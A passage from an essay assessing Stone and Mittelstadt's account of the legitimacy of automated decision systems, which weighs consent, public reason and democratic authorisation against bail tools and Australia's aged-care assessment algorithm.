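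Stone and Mittelstadt's reading of Calo and Citron is less convincing. Calo and Citron begin with Arkansas, where in 2016 the state's human services department began using an algorithm instead of nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how the system worked. Stone and Mittelstadt think the lesson is about "how", because administrators without expertise make mistakes and can't give the explanations that due process requires.

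Calo and Citron's main argument is more basic. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws, so they ask "why Congress is permitted to hand off power to agencies". The usual answer is that the world is too complicated for legislators, and agencies have the expertise and flexibility to deal with it. An agency that hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand gives up the qualities that justified giving it power. Their argument is therefore about who has the right to decide, and expertise is part of what gives an agency that right.

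In Calo and Citron's account, an elected legislature grants the power because the recipient has expertise. This answers an objection Stone and Mittelstadt could raise, that expertise alone gives nobody a right to govern. Stone and Mittelstadt already accept that a power-holder who breaks the conditions of a grant loses legitimacy, so they could accept most of Calo and Citron's argument. They could also use its example of Colorado's benefits system, which made decisions with more than 900 rules that had never gone through the public consultation required for new regulations, so programmers were in effect making law.

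The earlier paper *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* also distinguishes how a state uses its power, as in policing, from whether democratic processes still give it grounds to hold that power, as in the case of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data.

### Could good results be enough?

Some philosophers would reject this division. Richard Arneson defends a purely instrumental account, on which even democracy is legitimate only when, and because, it produces better results than the alternatives. Joseph Raz held that an authority is justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by using their own judgment. A medicines regulator is an example, since few patients could assess a drug trial themselves. On both accounts, competence can help determine who has legitimate authority.

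Stone and Mittelstadt's reply relies heavily on the example of the friend with the bank account, which is weaker against these opponents than it looks. Raz accepted that on some matters it is more important to decide for yourself than to decide well. Your friend's savings are probably such a matter, so Raz could agree that you have no right to them and still think that a competent regulator has authority over medicines.

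Public decisions also differ from private ones because somebody has to make them for other people. Your friend can manage their own money if you don't step in, but a defendant can't decide their own bail, because the decision also affects possible victims. The choice is then between one decision-maker and another, and it seems more reasonable to prefer whoever would decide best.

A closer comparison is a retired judge who walks into a courtroom, takes an empty seat on the bench and starts ruling on bail. Even if the rulings were excellent and the procedure faultless, most people would still say that the retired judge had no right to make them. This supports Stone and Mittelstadt better than the example of the friend does, but an instrumentalist can explain it too. On that view, rules of appointment are justified by their results, because courts would soon be terrible if anyone could take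 them over.

The apartheid example has a similar weakness. It shows that an illegitimate regime can sometimes use power permissibly, but not that the regime's illegitimacy is independent of its results. Apartheid's results were monstrous, so an instrumentalist would call the regime illegitimate for that reason and still approve of the law against murder as one of the few good laws it enforced.

The remaining argument is from equality, and Lazar states it more fully than Stone and Mittelstadt do in this part of their paper. When one person has power over another, they don't stand as equals, even if the powerful person behaves well. If the people subject to the power have authorised it, their equality is restored, because the power-holder also depends on them. Good results can't restore it, because people ruled by a benevolent master are still not his equals. Anyone who accepts this argument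 has a reason to care about who holds power that doesn't depend on the example of the friend. Others may share Reglitz's suspicion that accounts of legitimacy have a "democratic bias", which would rule out useful global authorities before anyone had considered what they could achieve.

The two sides would probably agree about a mediocre bail tool from an unaccountable vendor. They would disagree if a company built one that led to fewer needless detentions and fewer crimes than any arrangement voters would choose. On Arneson's view, those results could give the company the right to that power. Stone and Mittelstadt could accept that a court should use the tool, all things considered, but defendants and other citizens could still object that nobody had given the company that right.

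## Consent, public reason and democratic authorisation as grounds of legitimacy

Stone and Mittelstadt ask what, other than good results, could entitle a company to run a bail tool. They draw on three theories of the state, which ground its authority in consent, public reason or democratic authorisation. As pluralists, they think the right ground for a system depends on the kind of power involved and on how burdensome it would be to legitimate that power. They don't think anyone has to legitimate a system just because a method exists. They think many systems should be abolished, and that showing a system can't meet any of these standards strengthens the case for abolishing it.

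### Consent

The argument from consent starts with the freedom to run your own life. A state that enforces a law you disagree with restricts that freedom. But if you gave the state this power because you thought it served your interests, the state's use of it extends your freedom. Private companies rely on a similar idea when they ask customers to sign a contract.

Consent has to be informed, and two kinds of opacity make that difficult. Operational opacity means that a system's owner may keep its details secret, and people often don't know when it is making decisions about them, so they can't consent to it. Technical opacity remains even after full disclosure, because a model can combine millions of interdependent features, and any explanation a layperson could follow would leave most of them out. Stone and Mittelstadt add that informed consent arguably requires knowing what data went into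 the model, how the organisation uses it, and what result to expect.

Better disclosure could remove much of the operational opacity. They are more pessimistic about technical opacity, since some people will never understand these systems well enough to give meaningful consent. That standard of understanding may be too high. Patients consent to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it works, provided they know the risks and the alternatives. A loan applicant could know which records the bank's software uses and how often it is wrong without understanding the model.

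Consent also has to be voluntary, which requires a reasonable alternative. Sometimes there is only one provider, as when a defendant faces a court that uses a risk tool. In other sectors, every provider may use an automated system. An alternative may also exist but be impractical, as when a school without algorithmic admissions is too far away. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) makes a related point about government, holding that consent requires a practical capacity to understand and shape the arrangements, and that without it there is only "the appearance of consent produced by the absence of alternatives".

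Distance is a smaller obstacle for a family with a car, so the same admissions algorithm could have the valid consent of richer parents but not of poorer ones. If consent were the standard, Stone and Mittelstadt conclude, marginalised people would more often be subject to illegitimate systems. The standard may still be right, since power over people with no way out may be harder to justify, but it means that consent can't legitimate many of the systems that matter most. Stone and Mittelstadt think consent suits only low-stakes uses, where people can reasonably go without what is on offer, as they can with loyalty-scheme discounts but not with bail.

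### Public reason

Rawls's account of public reason starts with reasonable citizens, who propose only rules they would accept themselves. They recognise that other reasonable people will disagree with them about morality and politics, because the questions are hard and people's experiences differ. On Stone and Mittelstadt's reading, Rawls concludes that power is legitimate only if its use accords with a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. This doesn't require anyone's actual agreement. The constitution's defenders must be able to justify its essentials, such as equal political rights, with public reasons, which draw on common sense and uncontroversial science. A passage of scripture is not a public reason, because reasonable people of another faith can reject it.

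In a 2018 article, Reuben Binns, an Oxford researcher on the ethics of computing, proposed extending this idea to algorithms. When a bank and a loan applicant disagree about a scoring system, public reasons would give them common ground, and having to give such reasons would limit what the bank may do.

Stone and Mittelstadt object that Rawls had a good reason to restrict public reason to constitutional essentials. He wanted public reasons to be complete, that is, able to settle most of the questions people apply them to, and he thought agreement was much harder to reach on detailed policy. Most questions about automated systems are detailed ones, such as how much bias is acceptable and who should monitor the results.

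Their main example is a tool that predicts reoffending. Adding a third, lower threshold to the hypothetical court of 1,000 defendants makes the choice clearer.

| Threshold for detention | Harmless defendants detained | Arrests not prevented | Needless detentions accepted per prevented arrest, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 110 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 160 | 60 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 310 | 10 | 4 |

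Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 100 false positives. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 adds 150 and removes another 50 false negatives. The last column follows from the scores and equals (1 − *t*)/*t* for any threshold *t*. For example, of five defendants who each score 0.2, on average one will have a new arrest and four will not, so a court that detains all five accepts four needless detentions to prevent one arrest.

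No uncontroversial fact shows whether one, two or four is the right number. The answer depends partly on disputed claims about what jail does to people's jobs, health and families. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that whoever chooses the number has to rely on private reasons, drawn from their own moral, religious or philosophical outlook.

That conclusion is premature. Someone who wants a threshold of 0.5 can appeal to liberty, and someone who wants 0.2 can appeal to safety. Both are public reasons, even though they don't settle the dispute. Binns also needs public reason only as a constraint, which can exclude some options without choosing among the rest. For instance, it could forbid a lower threshold for members of an unpopular religion. Stone and Mittelstadt can accept this, because they still want public reasons for constitutional essentials. But the court would need a fair way to choose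 between the thresholds that public reason allows.

One of Stone and Mittelstadt's two exceptions draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that some technologies now belong to the basic structure of society because they influence its major institutions. Stone and Mittelstadt think public reason would be complete enough for those systems, but their own example of bail makes this doubtful. Bail decisions determine who is free before trial, which is a very basic question, but they still involve a choice as detailed as the one between 0.3 and 0.5.

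They also think public reason could work where the decision subjects have a lot in common, as in some professions. Surgeons might agree on what software should consider when it allocates operating time. Their patients would be much less likely to agree on how the software should rank them for surgery.

### Democratic authorisation

People who can't settle a question by argument can still vote on it. Drawing on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, Stone and Mittelstadt start from the same complaint as Lazar, that power makes people unequal. They argue that democracy answers this complaint by giving people equal influence, so that nobody has a greater capacity than anyone else to affect the outcome. This defence of voting doesn't rest on voters choosing well, and voters with equal influence could still approve a harsh bail law.

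One objection to democratic authorisation is that millions of people can't vote on every system, and any representatives they elect to do so will have more influence than they do. Kolodny's answer is to make representatives beholden to voters, who choose them in free and fair elections, hold them to the policies they campaigned on, and can contest their decisions afterwards. Many democracies already have institutions that come close to this. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore agree with Himmelreich that existing legislatures and regulators should authorise these systems, though they disagree with him about whether AI creates a new need for legitimation.

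Voters would have little control over any one system, since few people choose candidates for their views on risk scores. People who can't vote would have none. Immigration is one of Stone and Mittelstadt's examples of automated decision-making, but a visa applicant has no influence over the parliament that authorises the software, so equality among citizens doesn't answer the applicant's complaint.

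Another objection is that the public lacks the expertise to make technical decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt could reply that people should accept worse decisions in exchange for legitimate power, and they think this reply is sound in theory. But businesses often ignore moral demands that cost too much, so Stone and Mittelstadt look instead for a division of labour, modelled on insurance. Legislatures and regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital insurers must hold, and what discrimination is illegal, but they don't set individual premiums. They could set limits for automated systems in the same way and leave experts to decide how to comply.

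Specialists could set a detention threshold, as they could a premium, but Stone and Mittelstadt argued in their criticism of public reason that this number depends on a moral choice about which reasonable people disagree. If experts set it, they make that choice for everyone else. There seems to be no published reply to the paper that addresses this problem, but *Beyond transparency*, a 2025 article in the *Journal of Politics*, suggests a way round it. The article proposes that officials justify whole systems to the public by politically determined standards, so that citizens depend less on AI experts. A legislature could decide, for instance, to accept at most three needless detentions to prevent one arrest. Statisticians could then work out that the threshold must be at least 0.25.

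The last objection is that no real democracy gives people equal influence, because money and education are so unevenly distributed. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a procedure can confer some legitimacy without being perfectly equal, although some procedures are too unequal to confer any. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) includes a scale of this kind, from "strong" to "failing". An arrangement is "strained" if, for example, its criteria are proprietary or its democratic basis is contested. It is "failing" if private actors exercise quasi-governmental authority without democratic authorisation.

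Stone and Mittelstadt define legitimacy as moral permissibility. This fits awkwardly with the idea that legitimacy comes in degrees, because we usually think an action is either permissible or not. If a bail system is only partly legitimate, it is unclear whether a court may use it. Stone and Mittelstadt could say that the less legitimate a system is, the stronger its subjects' complaint and the greater the benefits needed to outweigh that complaint.

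### How much power is still unauthorised?

Stone and Mittelstadt accept that many firms that price insurance, set loan conditions or screen job applicants may already hold their power legitimately under existing law. This concession is large because, if general commercial and anti-discrimination law is enough, much of the automated power in private hands is already authorised. Their critique then applies mainly to vendors that gain public power, like Northpointe, and to organisations where automation has changed the power they already held.

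*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) sets a stricter standard, based on early modern Protestant political thought. It requires participatory authorisation and gives representative communities the standing to consent to algorithmic power, contest it or refuse it. A statute written without algorithms in mind would probably not meet this standard.

The answer also depends on how specific an authorising law must be. If a statute only has to permit judges to consider risk scores, then Northpointe's power may be authorised after all, and Stone and Mittelstadt lose their best example. If the statute has to fix every parameter, legislators end up doing the experts' work. A middle position would fit their argument better, with the legislature settling the choices that matter most to decision subjects and on which reasonable people disagree, and leaving the rest to experts.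 Stone and Mittelstadt don't say where they would draw this line.

### A test case from Australian aged care

A dispute in Australia in late 2026 shows how much this matters. Stone and Mittelstadt don't discuss the case, so they may not agree with how their theories are applied to it here.

When older Australians apply for subsidised help at home, an assessor enters information into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm assigns each person a funding level. In *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) describes the algorithm as rules-based. Assessors can't change the level, even when they think it is clinically wrong.

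Papers released by the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show the chain of authority. Under the Aged Care Act 2024, officials must classify people by criteria, methods or procedures that the rules prescribe. On 31 October 2025, the day before the Act took effect, the department issued a new assessment manual. It allowed assessors to override the algorithm only to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care. They were not allowed to move anyone from, say, level 3 of home support to level 4.

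The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that public information didn't adequately explain how assessors' entries produced results. The department had published details of the classification algorithm on 6 October, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce a result from them. The Ombudsman didn't test whether the classifications were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong.

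The testing of the algorithm is also disputed. Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, nobody trialled the algorithm before its introduction. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing cites about 22,000 trial assessments from 2023. Both claims can be true if the trial tested the questions and not the final algorithm, and the Ombudsman said the trial involved an earlier version of the tool. Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the trial data, said it was outside their remit to judge whether the system was good enough to replace a human decision-maker. According to the department's papers, they also advised running such a system for a while before letting it affect funding.

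Consent can't make this system legitimate, because the government is the only source of the subsidy and only people who can afford private care have a real alternative. Public reason doesn't settle whether the system is legitimate either. The department defends standard scoring as a consistent way to share limited money, while the Ombudsman stresses older people's well-being and independence. Reasonable people can accept both considerations and still disagree about who should receive level 4.

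Democratic authorisation is a stronger ground. An elected parliament passed the Act, and the Act lets others work out the method, much as insurance law does. But the Act itself doesn't specify the method. The Ombudsman believes current law gives assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's decision. Yet 21 federal politicians from different parties have signed an open letter calling for human oversight to return, which suggests that the question isn't settled in Parliament. Taking the final decision away from assessors changes who holds power, so on Stone and Mittelstadt's account a legislature should make that choice openly.

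Parliament is now contesting the arrangement, as Kolodny's account requires. Aged Care Guide reports that Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokesperson, has introduced a bill that would let assessors vary the result. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to allow overrides. The government has offered less. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year. "Strained" seems a fair grade for the system so far, because it has a democratic basis but that basis is contested, and the people it affects have had to wait more than a year for a way to challenge its results.

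But restoring the override would not necessarily make the system more democratic. Assessors are unelected and work for organisations that share A$1.5 billion in government contracts. Parliament can examine and amend one published set of rules much more easily than it can supervise thousands of separate judgments. If legitimacy depends on equal influence, an algorithm whose rules Parliament had debated could be more legitimate than an assessor's discretion.

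The best reason for an override is that it would catch mistakes, but this concerns how power is used rather than who may hold it. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review, and most of these demands also concern how power is used. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) would count such procedures as part of legitimacy, because its standard for public agencies comes from administrative law. Stone and Mittelstadt would support many of these reforms but deny that such reforms entitle anyone to decide.

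A precise law is also not enough if officials don't put it into the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* is about an Australian system that can suspend or cancel job seekers' income support. Parliament changed the law, but the responsible department failed to implement the change. The insurance model assumes that experts work within the limits a legislature sets, and in this case they did not.

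### Systems that cross borders

The aged-care system is at least accountable to a single parliament. Stone and Mittelstadt also mention GOV.UK Chat, a trial chatbot that used OpenAI's technology to answer questions about British government services. They worry that it gives a private company power over the public's dealings with the state. British voters can influence whether their government buys such a service, but they have no vote on the American laws that govern OpenAI or on the company's decisions about its models.

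A large market can impose conditions on foreign suppliers. The European Union's AI Act regulates systems by risk, although, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains, it will not take full effect until 2028. A small country has less bargaining power and may have to choose between a product designed for another market and no product. Even if its citizens had equal influence over that choice, they could have almost no influence over how the system works.
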